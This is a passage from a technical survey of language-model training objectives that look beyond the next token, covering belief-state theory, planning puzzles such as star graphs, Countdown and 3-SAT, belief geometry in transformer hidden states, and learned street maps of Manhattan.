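The summary head is discarded after training. The right-to-left model is as large as the main one and trains on the same data, which roughly doubles the computation. Mahajan and colleagues leave the extra computation out of their comparisons, as is usual when one model serves as a teacher for another.

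### Latent lookahead

The objectives so far change only training. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) adds computation that the model also uses during generation. At selected positions, the model appends its hidden state to its own input as if it were another token, runs again, appends the new hidden state, and repeats this until it has $\tau$ extra vectors. A final pass lets these vectors attend to each other in both directions, and the $j$-th is trained to predict $x_{t+j}$. Training adds this loss to the next-token loss, and the model generates its next visible token from the first extra vector.

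No tokens are sampled along the way, so the extra vectors depend only on the text up to $t$, and each prediction again gives a separate probability distribution for one later token. The extra positions can attend to all of that text, so no single hidden state has to summarise it. The objective trains the model to predict later tokens before it chooses the next one.

Each training step needs $\tau$ passes through the network to produce the vectors. Handling the $n$ selected positions one at a time would take $n\tau$ passes, but Noci and colleagues prevent the groups at different positions from attending to each other, so the groups can run in parallel.

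### Which histories each objective separates

The table uses the small languages to compare the guarantees. It shows whether a perfectly trained model must have different hidden states after the two possible first tokens (A and B, or D and S). It assumes that each extra prediction depends only on $h_t$ and any true tokens the method supplies, which excludes DeepSeek's modules and latent lookahead. In the third language, the text is A or B, then fifty Cs, then the first letter again.

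| Objective | ACA, BCB | DAA, DBB, SAB, SBA | Fifty Cs in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | no | no | no |
| Parallel heads, one extra token | yes | no | no |
| JTP, one extra token | yes | yes | no |
| Bag of words over the whole rest | yes | no | yes |
| Learned summary | no | no | no |
| Belief State Transformer | yes | yes | yes |
| NextLat | yes | yes | yes |

A "no" means only that the loss allows identical hidden states. A real right-to-left model probably still records the letter it has just read, and the learned summary would then pass that on.

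Teoh and colleagues also measured the training speed of several of these methods in the same setting, a 1.3-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor. The last column gives training steps per second with one, two and eight tokens beyond the next.

| Objective | Parameters in training | Parameters for generation | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 1.32 billion | 1.32 billion | 3.09 |
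| Parallel heads | 1.37, 1.42, 1.72 billion | 1.32 billion | 2.80, 2.58, 1.70 |
| JTP | 1.34 billion | 1.34 billion | 3.15, 2.92, 2.02 |
| NextLat | 1.40 billion | 1.32 billion | 3.09, 2.79, 1.73 |
| Belief State Transformer | 2.57 billion | 1.32 billion | 0.89 |

The Belief State Transformer's figure already reflects training on only a tenth of the pairs. JTP's small lead over plain next-token training is probably an artefact of how the software compiled the two programs. NextLat slows down with more steps because it computes its predictions one after another, whereas JTP computes them in parallel. However, NextLat's guarantee needs only one step, and with one step it is as fast as next-token training.

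### What the theorems assume

The positive theorems assume that training reaches a perfect optimum, where the model's predictions are exactly right for every text that can occur. They don't establish how close a model with a small remaining error comes to a belief state. If leaving out a fact raises the loss by 3 units on one token in 100,000, the average loss rises by only 0.00003, so a model can leave out many such facts and still have an almost optimal average loss.

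Sometimes a single hidden state is too small to hold the full belief state. Suppose a text contains 4,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000, and the user may then ask for a verbatim copy. A belief state at the end of the text has to contain all the tokens, which takes about 53,000 bits. A hidden state of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each can hold only about 33,000. A transformer with enough attention could still make the copy by looking back at the tokens. For such texts, an objective that pushes everything through one vector competes with attention, which already works.

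The theorem's update condition did not hold exactly in NextLat's own pretraining runs on web text. The error in predicting the next hidden state rose near the end of training, as the learning rate fell, and Teoh and colleagues tried to fix this without success. Even so, the main model accepted more and more of the tokens drafted by the dynamics model. Teoh and colleagues suggest that the scale or geometry of the hidden states changed while the predictions made from them stayed coherent.

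The theorems also concern what $h_t$ contains, but the finished model may use little of it. Once a developer discards the dynamics model or the backward encoder, only the output layer uses $h_t$, and only to compute next-token probabilities. Later positions get their information from the lower layers. If these objectives make a model better at generating text, the gain must come from how the extra loss changes those layers during training, which the theorems don't describe.

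## Controlled tests on planning puzzles

The theorems assume a perfect optimum, at which a next-token predictor also solves any puzzle that has a definite answer. To study whether gradient descent reaches that optimum, researchers use small puzzles in which an early token depends on a goal several steps away. In these puzzles, multi-token prediction and next-latent prediction often find solutions that next-token training misses, although the same network could represent them.

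### One hard choice in a star graph

Bachmann and Nagarajan built their path-finding puzzle on a star graph, in which several separate chains of nodes, or arms, start from one central node. The model reads the graph as a shuffled list of edges, then the centre and a goal node at the end of one arm. It has to write out the path from the centre to the goal. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three arms:

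- Edges: 2→7, 4→9, 5→10, 1→3, 4→5, 8→2, 10→6, 4→8, 9→1
- Centre: 4
- Goal: 7
- Answer: 4, 8, 2, 7

Three edges leave node 4, so the step to 8 requires a choice. Only one edge leaves 8, and only one leaves 2. A person would probably work backward from the goal, finding the edge that ends in 7 and then the edge that ends in 2, which starts at 8.

Teacher forcing lets the model find most of the answer by an easier method. When the model predicts 2, its input already contains the correct 8, so it only has to find the edge that starts with 8. It can find 7 after 2 the same way, and neither step requires knowing the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. The shortcut fails only at the first step after the centre.

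They trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a non-transformer architecture. Each saw 200,000 examples with node numbers from a range of 100. The models fitted the training examples, but on new graphs of the same shape with $d$ arms they found the right path only about $1/d$ of the time, the rate expected from picking an arm at random. To check for the shortcut, the experimenters placed a random neighbour of the centre in the answer and let the model continue. Except on graphs with many arms, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time. In the example above, a model given 4, 5 would continue with 10, 6, although the goal is 7.

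Once the model can predict the later nodes almost perfectly by following edges, their losses are close to zero and no longer carry a useful signal about the goal back to the first choice, which leaves only the loss on that one token.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this token is very hard to learn on its own. Tracing a path of $l$ steps backwards takes $l$ successive operations. If the model has to find each one among $|C|$ candidates, and a single wrong operation makes the final answer useless, the loss doesn't reflect which operations are already right. Under these assumptions, learning takes time on the order of $|C|^l$. With four candidates and five steps, there are 1,024 combinations. A loss on each intermediate node would let the model learn the operations one at a time, but the model can use the shortcut to predict those nodes without learning the operations.

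In Frydenlund's experiments, models that had to predict only the first node after the centre, with no later nodes and therefore no shortcut to learn, failed in all 44 runs. This means the shortcut hurts the model by leaving it with too little supervision to find the real solution, not by crowding that solution out. Frydenlund also supplied the correct earlier nodes at test time, so the models' own mistakes could not have misled them. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes such mistakes as a later consequence, since a wrong first node can lead to further errors during generation.

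Bachmann and Nagarajan also found two changes that helped. The first was to have the model write the path from the goal back to the centre. This made every step a lookup, and even models trained from scratch solved the puzzle. The second, called teacherless training, replaced the answer in the model's input with copies of a dummy token, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph and the question alone. Frydenlund counted only 5 of 15 settings where this worked. On most graphs the models could not even fit the training data. In one case where it worked, accuracy rose first for the nodes nearest the goal.

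### Predicting one extra token

Teacherless training removes the true answer from the input. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, kept the true answer in the input and added parallel heads, each a single linear layer. They used only the next-token head to generate answers, so the extra heads could help only by changing what the rest of the network learned.

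The star graph had two paths of five nodes each, counting the centre, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Models trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50% regardless of the amount of training data. A 16-million-parameter model trained to predict one additional token reached 100% with 500,000 training examples. The models' accuracies are averages over three runs.

One extra token is a surprisingly short horizon for this result, because the goal is four steps from the centre. The puzzle's structure suggests an explanation. On a path $c, a, b, e, g$, where $c$ is the centre and $g$ the goal, the model has to trace three steps back from $g$ to predict $a$ at the centre. The extra head at the centre has to predict $b$, which is only two steps back, and it can't find $b$ by following an edge from $a$ because $a$ is not yet in the input. At $a$, the extra target is $e$, one step back from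 the goal. At $b$, it is the goal itself, which the question contains. The extra losses therefore reward short parts of the backward trace, and the model can build up to the full trace from them. This is an inference from the puzzle, and the five-node experiments don't test it separately.

Huang and colleagues then removed the shortcut in a different way, using a binary tree in which every node along the path branches in two, so the node already written never determines the next one. Models trained on next-token prediction did learn this puzzle, and they improved with more data and larger size. Multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially with little data or a small model, and the researchers conclude that it does more than disable the shortcut.

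The tree results also fit the missing-supervision explanation. The last choice on a path through the tree requires tracing one step back from the goal, the choice before it requires two, and so on. Each answer therefore contains easy and hard versions of the same problem, and a model trained on next-token prediction has to learn them all. The star graph has the same easy versions in principle, but the model doesn't need to learn them because it can follow edges instead.

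The tree comparison is less informative for large models and large datasets. Huang and colleagues point out that a fixed tree shape allows only a finite number of puzzles. With about 500,000 examples and 10 million parameters, a next-token model might memorise every puzzle and score perfectly on the test without planning.

### Countdown and 3-SAT

They also tested two puzzles with many possible combinations. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, with 90, 8, 20 and 50 and a target of 24, one solution is 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30, 720 ÷ 30 = 24. In 3-SAT, the player sets variables to true or false so that every clause holds. A clause is a condition such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". In both puzzles, an early choice can make a full solution impossible.

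The table gives test accuracy in percent by the number of tokens the model learned to predict at each position, where one means ordinary next-token training.

| Tokens predicted | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.27 | 10.40 |
| 2 | 60.36 | 28.17 |
| 3 | 63.20 | 69.50 |
| 4 | 62.09 | 63.10 |
| 5 | 62.75 | 82.83 |
| 6 | 63.17 | 82.00 |
| 7 | 64.93 | 87.47 |

The gain on 3-SAT is large. The formulas had seven variables and so 128 possible assignments, which means a random guess would find a unique solution 0.8% of the time. Next-token training did better than that but was still wrong about 90% of the time.

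On Countdown, one extra token made no difference and six added less than five points. The 3-SAT model had 5.3 million parameters and 50,000 training examples, while the Countdown model had 85 million parameters and a million examples. The difference in gains between the two puzzles fits the binary tree results, where extra targets helped most when data were scarce, but it could equally come from the puzzles themselves. Each Countdown score is the model's best during training, so differences of one or two points are hard to interpret.

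Noci and colleagues report that latent lookahead beat next-token training on mazes, Sudoku and ProsQA, a set of logic questions. Their models also do extra computation while generating, so the gains may not come from the training objective alone.

### How a two-layer model can reason backwards

To see why one extra token helps, Huang and colleagues analysed the smallest version of the star graph, with two arms and one node between the centre and each end. One input is 3 7 6 0 7 2 3 6 0 3. The first eight numbers are the edges 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6. The last two are the goal, 0, and the centre, 3. The model should continue with 6 and then 0.

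Their model is a simplified transformer with two attention layers, which keeps each layer's output separate instead of adding it into one vector. It can predict the 6 as follows:

1. In layer 1, every position attends to the position just before it. The last position, which holds the centre, picks up the goal, 0. The position that holds the 0 in the edge 6→0 picks up the 6.
2. In layer 2, the last position searches for another 0 and finds the one in the edge 6→0. A learned penalty keeps it from matching the 0 in the question.
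3. The last position reads what layer 1 stored there, the 6, and outputs it.

Huang and colleagues call this reverse reasoning, because the model starts with the goal and looks up the node before it.

Let $Z$ be the matrix of input tokens, one row per position, and let $S^{(1)}$ and $S^{(2)}$ hold the attention weights of the two layers. For the last position $T$, the two heads compute

$$p_{\text{next}} = S^{(2)}_{T}\, S^{(1)} Z, \qquad p_{\text{extra}} = S^{(1)}_{T}\, Z.$$

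The extra head reads from layer 1, so its loss doesn't depend on layer 2. Its target is the goal, which in this format is always the second-to-last token of the input. From the first training step, the extra loss therefore pushes layer 1 to attend one position back. Huang and colleagues prove that the weight on this position exceeds all the others by a margin that grows without limit. Once layer 1 has learned this, the next-token loss only has to train layer 2 to match equal tokens, which is much easier than learning both lookups together.

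With the next-token loss alone, layer 1 gets its training signal only through layer 2. At the start of training, layer 2 spreads its attention evenly over all ten positions, so the predicted probability of the middle node is an average over everything that layer 1 has read. The position just before the last one always holds the goal, never the middle node. Huang and colleagues calculate how the probability $\mu$ of the correct token changes with the weight $w(k)$ on the position $k$ steps back, averaged over random graphs:

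$$\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial w(1)} = \frac{1}{10}\Big(\frac{1}{648} - \frac{1}{100}\Big) \approx -0.0008, \qquad \frac{\partial \mu}{\partial w(k)} = \frac{1}{10}\Big(\frac{1}{648} + \frac{1}{400}\Big) \approx 0.0004 \quad (k \ge 2).$$

Although the network can represent the reverse-reasoning solution under either objective, the next-token gradient initially moves it away from that solution. It lowers the weight on the previous position and raises the weights on positions further back, which is the opposite of what reverse reasoning needs.

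The trained two-layer models match this analysis. With one extra token, layer 1 attends sharply to the goal while the model predicts the middle node, but this pattern does not appear with next-token training alone.

The proof depends on several simplifications:

- It treats training as two separate stages, with the extra loss alone first and then the next-token loss with layer 1 frozen. In real training, all losses act at once.
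- The isolated signal exists because the extra head reads from layer 1. In an ordinary transformer with parallel heads, the heads read the end of the shared network, so the extra loss also depends on the later layers.
- The circuit in the proof gets the next token wrong. After the model writes 6, layer 1 still picks up the goal and layer 2 still returns 6, where the answer should be 0. The loss on this step is large, but its gradient almost vanishes.

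Because of the third point, the proof explains how a model can learn the hard choice but not how it learns to write the whole path. The puzzle also gives the extra head an unusually clean target, one that is certain and always in the same place. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* reports that in ordinary text, a noisy part of the extra heads' gradient interferes with next-token learning, and more so in larger models.

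### The check in an eight-layer transformer

Huang and colleagues then trained a standard transformer with eight layers, eight attention heads per layer and 25 million parameters. They used a million star graphs, each with five paths of five nodes, and compared next-token training with training to predict three tokens at a time. For the hard first choice, they averaged attention weights over all heads in each layer and over 544 test examples.

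| | Next-token training | Three tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 97% | 100% |
| Test accuracy | 20% | 100% |
| Node with most attention | Centre | Goal |
| Layers where this is strongest | 7 and 8 | 3 and 4 |

The next-token model fitted nearly all its training examples, but its test accuracy was the same as guessing at random among five arms. It must have memorised the training examples instead of learning a general method.

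The attention patterns confirm part of the two-layer account. The model attends to the goal halfway through the network, with several layers left to use it, as it would if it reasoned backward from the goal. But any correct method has to use the goal, so this attention can't show that the model then traces the path back node by node. Averaging over heads could also hide the steps of such a trace. A stronger test would change the hidden state at an intermediate node on the path and check whether the model picks a different arm.

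### Next-latent prediction on the same puzzles

Teoh and colleagues compared NextLat with several other objectives on star graphs, using 200,000 examples and 100 node numbers, as Bachmann and Nagarajan had. In each case they set the horizon so that the goal was within reach from the centre. NextLat stayed close to 100% accuracy on all three graph shapes, the largest of which had seven arms of six nodes each. The Belief State Transformer solved the two smaller shapes but began to fail on the largest. Neither parallel heads nor JTP succeeded on all three.

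Teoh and colleagues trained models on 500,000 Countdown problems. Models trained with the next-token objective solved 33.1% of test problems, and the Belief State Transformer solved 42.3%. The table gives the other objectives' accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, by the number of steps beyond the next token.

| Objective | 1 step | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel heads | 39.2 | 49.7 | 57.3 |
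| JTP | 39.0 | 49.4 | 55.0 |
| NextLat | 54.8 | 57.6 | 58.7 |

NextLat beats parallel heads by more than 15 points at one step but by only 1.4 points at eight, which fits the theorem that one step is enough for NextLat. Teoh and colleagues also trained versions using only part of the NextLat loss. With only the error in predicting the next hidden state, accuracy at one step was 50.7%. With only the term that compares token probabilities, it was 38.2%, about the same as for parallel heads. Most of the gain therefore comes from the hidden-state target.

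Another difference may contribute to it. Teoh and colleagues apply the hidden-state loss to the puzzle statement but don't score token predictions there, so NextLat trains the hidden states directly while the model is still reading the numbers.

Most arithmetic errors occurred in the last of the three equations. The models reached it without a workable plan and then wrote a false equation that gave the target. At one step, NextLat's last equation was correct 54.8% of the time, compared with 42.3% for the next best method. These scores measure behaviour, so they don't show whether a hidden state early in the answer contains the later equations.

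### Why the scores differ between papers

Versions of the same puzzle can differ greatly in difficulty. Next-token training scored 60% on Huang and colleagues' version of Countdown and 33% on Teoh and colleagues', with models of similar size. Huang and colleagues used twice as many examples and kept every number, including intermediate results, below 100, which leaves fewer combinations to consider. They also reported the best score during training. Teoh and colleagues allowed larger intermediate numbers, gave each integer up to 10,000 its own token, and inserted eight pause tokens between the problem and the answer, which give the model extra positions for computation before it writes an equation.

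Results on star graphs depend on the amount of training data and the range of node numbers. The papers that introduced the Belief State Transformer and JTP reported better results for those methods than Teoh and colleagues found, but those papers used 50 node numbers instead of 100 and generated new graphs for every training step.

A formula of Frydenlund's shows how much the range of numbers changes the task. With $V$ node numbers and $D$ arms of $M$ nodes each, counting the centre, the number of possible puzzles is

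$$\frac{V!}{(V - D(M-1) - 1)!} \times D.$$

With two arms of five nodes, there are about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible puzzles with 100 node numbers and $1.8 \times 10^{15}$ with 50. In a fixed set of 200,000 examples, almost every graph appears with only one goal. A model can then fit the training set by learning accidental links between node numbers and answers, which don't carry over to new graphs.

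### Token order, more data and other remedies

If these accidental links were the only problem, more data should make next-token training work. Frydenlund tested this with two million examples, reshuffling the edges of every graph on each pass through the data. The models were small decoder-only transformers, the usual type for language models, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The table shows the percentage of 11 next-token training runs that solved each version of the puzzle.

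| Edges | Question | Answer to learn | 2 arms | 3 arms | 4 arms | 5 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | After the graph | Path | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shuffled | Before the graph | Path | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shuffled | After the graph | Path reversed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| In order within each arm | After the graph | Path | 100 | 36 | 9 | 9 |
| In order within each arm | Before the graph | Path | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

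More data didn't help while the edges were shuffled, but token order made a large difference. When each arm's edges stay together, the model can find the goal in the list and jump back a fixed number of positions to the start of that arm, which takes the same number of layers however long the arm is. With shuffled edges, the model has to connect them one by one, which in Frydenlund's simplest algorithms takes more layers for longer arms. Putting the question first helps because the hidden states at the edges can depend on the goal only if the goal comes before them.

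Frydenlund also showed that the shuffled version is solvable in principle by writing an explicit algorithm that a decoder-only transformer could carry out. No decoder-only model learned it, even when every training graph also appeared with a different goal, although the extra goals reduced overfitting. They also helped an encoder-decoder model, whose encoder can attend to the graph in both directions. With next-token training, this model solved the shuffled puzzle in up to 45% of runs, depending on the number of arms. Frydenlund therefore attributes the failure to the combination of teacher forcing and a decoder-only model, rather than to teacher forcing alone, and doubts that it extends to tasks that don't require rebuilding a graph from shuffled edges.

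*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) revisits whether decoder-only models can learn the task with teacher forcing, which the earlier experiments had left open. It agrees that the shortcut absorbs the supervision from every answer token except the first choice. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) proposes a different remedy, an objective that does not require the model to predict tokens in one fixed order. A model trained this way has to use information from both directions, so it can learn the easy backward route without a reversed answer.

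Nagarajan answered some of these objections in an online FAQ. Readers had pointed out that existing language models solve the puzzle easily. He replied that the experiments concern a skill that a model doesn't have yet and has to learn from demonstrations. He accepts that reinforcement learning or written-out intermediate steps could teach the skill. He also expects next-token training to succeed on a mixture of short and long paths, because the short ones would provide the stepwise supervision that is missing when all paths have the same length.

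He also concedes that total failure occurs only when paths don't branch, and natural language does branch. He still claims that even when a next-token model eventually learns the right method, it may first waste data and computation on shortcuts. The binary tree comes closest to testing this because its paths branch. Models trained on next-token prediction learned to plan on it, but they usually had to be larger or see more data to match models trained on multi-token prediction.

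## Controlled tests where the true state is known

Experimenters can test what a model's hidden states contain, which puzzle scores don't show, by generating the training text from a process whose rules they know. They can then calculate what a perfect observer would know after each token and compare that with the network's hidden states. In such tests, models trained on next-token prediction often keep more information about the future than the loss at one position requires. Their representations of the process can also contain errors that barely show up in next-token accuracy. Training on longer horizons corrects some of these errors and causes others.

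### What a perfect observer would believe

A hidden Markov model generates text using a few internal states. At each step it emits a token and moves to another state, with fixed probabilities. An observer sees the tokens but never the states. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. It has three states, one for each step of the cycle.

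An observer who knows these rules but starts reading at an unknown point can only assign a probability to each process state. This list of probabilities, $\eta$, is a belief state, because it determines the odds of every continuation. When token $x$ arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

The entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a process in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator is the total probability of $x$, which makes the new list add up to one. For the example process, the rule gives these beliefs:

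| Text read so far | Belief (0 next, 1 next, random bit next) | Chance that the next token is 0 | If it is 0, chance that another 0 follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The next-token probabilities are the same in all three rows, so a model could get them right without distinguishing the three histories, but it has to distinguish them to predict the following token accurately.

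### Belief states in next-token networks

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on two other processes, using only the next-token loss. The networks had four layers, 64-dimensional hidden states and a context of ten tokens. After training, the researchers ran every possible input through each network, calculated the true belief state for each input, and fitted a linear map from the hidden states to the belief states.

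One process, Mess3, has three states and three tokens. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, and the points that an observer of Mess3 can reach form a fractal. The linear map recovered this fractal from the final hidden states. The fractal appeared gradually during training, and it was still there when the experimenters fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the pairing of beliefs with inputs, the map sent every point to the middle of the triangle, so the fractal doesn't come from the fitting procedure.

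However, Mess3 is a weak test of whether a model represents more than it needs to predict the next token. Each belief state gives different next-token probabilities, so any accurate next-token predictor has to distinguish the belief states in its last layer.

The other process, RRXOR, is a stronger test. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't affect the odds of the second, but it is needed to predict the third. An observer can reach 36 belief states, and many of them share the same next-token odds.

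For RRXOR, the linear map failed on every individual layer, including the final one, but succeeded on the concatenated hidden states of all layers. Distances between beliefs in this combined representation matched the true distances with an $R^2$ of 0.95, but matched the distances between next-token probabilities with an $R^2$ of only 0.31. The network therefore kept distinctions that made no difference to its next-token prediction.

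The 0.95 is less impressive than it looks because the map was fitted to the true beliefs, so any successful fit would match them well. Fitting is also easier with all layers than with one, because the map has several times as many inputs. The shuffling and held-out checks were for Mess3. Still, the result would be hard to explain if the network kept only the next-token odds.

### Why the theorem still holds

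Hu and colleagues proved that a model can predict the next token perfectly without its final hidden state being a belief state. The RRXOR result is consistent with this, because the belief geometry was missing from the final layer, which only has to supply the next-token probabilities.

It is useful for earlier layers to keep more information. Shai and colleagues argue that if two histories lead to different probabilities over future text, their next-token probabilities will differ after some continuation, and a model that has discarded the difference can't recover it. This argument is a theorem for recurrent networks, whose current state is their only record of the past.

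The argument is weaker for a transformer, because later positions can attend to earlier ones. Shai and colleagues hypothesise that a transformer with the lowest possible loss must hold the belief state across the layers at every position. This seems too strong. In the language in which fifty Cs separate two matching letters, the hidden states at the Cs don't need to encode the first letter, because attention can look it up at the end. Tests with ten-token texts can't show how often trained networks rely on such lookups.

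Rick Goldstein also built a transformer by hand that predicts RRXOR perfectly without representing belief states linearly. Predicting RRXOR perfectly therefore doesn't require the linear geometry that gradient descent learned in these networks.

Shai and colleagues trained only with the full gradient, so their experiments don't show whether pre-caching, circuit sharing or both preserved the extra distinctions. They predict that a model that is perfect at multi-token prediction should have the same belief structure as a perfect next-token model but spread it differently across the layers.

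### How attention assembles a belief

Bayes' rule works in sequence, with each update starting from the result of the last one. Attention instead reads all earlier positions at once and adds up what it finds. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 deal with this mismatch. They propose that attention computes an approximate belief at position $d$,

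$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the belief before any text and $S_d$ is the process state after token $d$. Each term is the correction that token $z_s$ would justify if it were the only token the model had seen.

In Mess3, the correction from a token is multiplied by $1-3x$ for each step into the past, where $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. With $x = 0.15$, the factor is 0.55, so the corrections from tokens one, two and three steps back are scaled by about 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17. The trained network's attention weights followed this decay and hardly depended on which tokens were present. When $x$ is above 1/3, the factor is negative and the corrections alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so a network with one attention head did poorly, but a network with two heads learned the predicted solution.

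The hidden states after attention formed a fractal that matched this formula and differed from the true one. The feed-forward network then reshaped it into the true fractal. Piotrowski and colleagues predict the attention step in detail but only describe the reshaping. Each Mess3 state has its own token, and the formula fits closely when a state emits its token about 20% to 60% of the time. The fit gradually worsens outside that range.

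Later work has tested a wider range of processes. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) used processes whose compact descriptions need the mathematics of quantum states or a generalisation of it. The networks' hidden states matched those descriptions but not classical approximations. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to transformers that model interacting agents.

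*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) examines what networks give up to stay compact. The study trained transformers on five small processes run in parallel, with their outputs merged into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. Representing beliefs about the joint state of all five processes takes 242 dimensions, while representing separate beliefs about each process takes only 10 in total. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the trained networks' hidden states, although the networks had room for many more.

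The experimenters then replaced some tokens with random ones. Because the observer can't tell which tokens are real, the five beliefs become linked, and tracking them separately loses information. The networks' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They expanded only later, recovering the missing information as training reduced the loss further. Next-token training can therefore pass through a stage where representations are compact but omit predictive information. As with Mess3, each process's belief corresponds one-to-one with its next-token odds, so these experiments don't test whether networks keep information that only later predictions need.

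### Taxi rides and a false map of Manhattan

Navigation on a street map is a much larger known process. Vafa and colleagues built a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets and turned taxi trips into text. Each sequence gives the pickup point and destination, followed by a list of compass directions. Some training sets used shortest routes, either exact or adjusted for simulated traffic, and another used 91 million random walks.

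Vafa and colleagues prove that a model must have recovered the map if it gives some probability to every legal turn and none to any illegal turn. A model that is almost always right may not be close to recovering it. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, until the board is full. A model that gives every column a probability of 1/7 at every move contains no information about the state of the board, but it predicts a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns rarely fill up before the end.

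They therefore checked longer continuations. For each model, they treated a turn as accepted if its probability was at least 1%, and used three further measures:

- Compression takes two different routes to the same intersection with the same destination. The model passes if every continuation it accepts after one route is also acceptable to it after the other.
- Distinction precision takes routes to different places. It is the share of continuations the model accepts after only one of them that are in fact legal from only that one.
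- Distinction recall is the share of real differences between the two places that the model's predictions reflect.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

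A linear probe correctly identifies the current intersection from the random-walk model's hidden states 99% of the time, but the model fails the compression test for half the places. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn, it scored 100% on compression, so its errors appear further along the route.

The compression test samples 30 continuations per pair, and a single disagreement counts as failure. If each continuation had an independent 2% chance of disagreement, the model would fail about 45% of pairs, so a score of 0.50 is compatible with a map that is mostly right.

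The reconstructed maps are better evidence that the errors are systematic. Vafa and colleagues rebuilt a street map from each model's routes, adding false streets only where a route required them. The random-walk model's map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, and the map rebuilt from those routes was much closer to the real one.

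Replacing 1% of the shortest-path model's turns with random legal ones reduced its share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced, and 74% of the time when three quarters were.

Some of the shortest-path model's poor scores reflect its training data. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn onto a longer route, which would lower its score on the distinction tests. The championship Othello model has the same problem because it learned from players who choose good moves. In the taxi experiments, changing the training routes affected the distinction scores far more than changing the objective did in later comparisons.

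### Four objectives on the same streets

Teoh and colleagues used the random-walk data to compare next-token training with three longer-horizon methods, namely parallel heads, JTP and NextLat. Each of the three had a horizon of eight steps beyond the next token. The models had 48 narrow layers and 88 million parameters, and they trained for six passes over the data because one pass left them short of their best performance.

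The comparison adds a measure of how compact the hidden states are, the effective rank. The experimenters collect the hidden states for a batch of text in a matrix and calculate its singular values $\sigma_i$, which give the amount of variation along each independent direction. The effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

Fifty equal singular values give a rank of 50. Two values in a nine-to-one ratio give a rank of about 1.4, since most of the variation is along one direction. In the last column of the table, a random legal turn replaces the model's choice 75% of the time.

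| Training | Next turn legal | Valid routes | Compression | Effective rank | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 100% | 97.0% | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85% |
| Parallel heads | 100% | 98.1% | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95% |
| JTP | 100% | 97.1% | 0.32 | 215.8 | 87% |
| NextLat | 100% | 98.7% | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95% |

The four models have similar next-turn accuracy but differ on the other measures, and NextLat scores best or ties for best on all of those. Its reconstructed map has fewer false streets, and most of them are local.

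The ordinary model also did better than the one Vafa and colleagues trained on the same data, which scored 0.50 on compression and 74% with detours. The newer model is much smaller, with 88 million parameters instead of 1.5 billion, but it trained for longer. Teoh and colleagues also tested only trips with a route of at most 50 turns, while the original test allowed 100. These changes raised the compression score by 0.15, more than twice the gain from adding NextLat.

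A low effective rank does not guarantee a consistent map. Parallel heads reduced the rank by almost two thirds but left compression unchanged. The ranks are also only partly comparable, because the experimenters read the hidden states from different places: the final layer for next-token training and NextLat, the input to the extra module's attention for JTP, and the output of the next-token head for parallel heads. The fairest comparison is therefore between next-token training (160.1) and NextLat (52.7).

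JTP's objective comes closer to requiring a belief state than next-token training does, but it doesn't require equivalent routes to have the same hidden state, because a belief state may hold any amount of irrelevant detail about the route. Even so, a perfect predictor would score 1.00 on compression whatever its hidden states looked like, so JTP's poor score of 0.32 means that its predictions contain errors.

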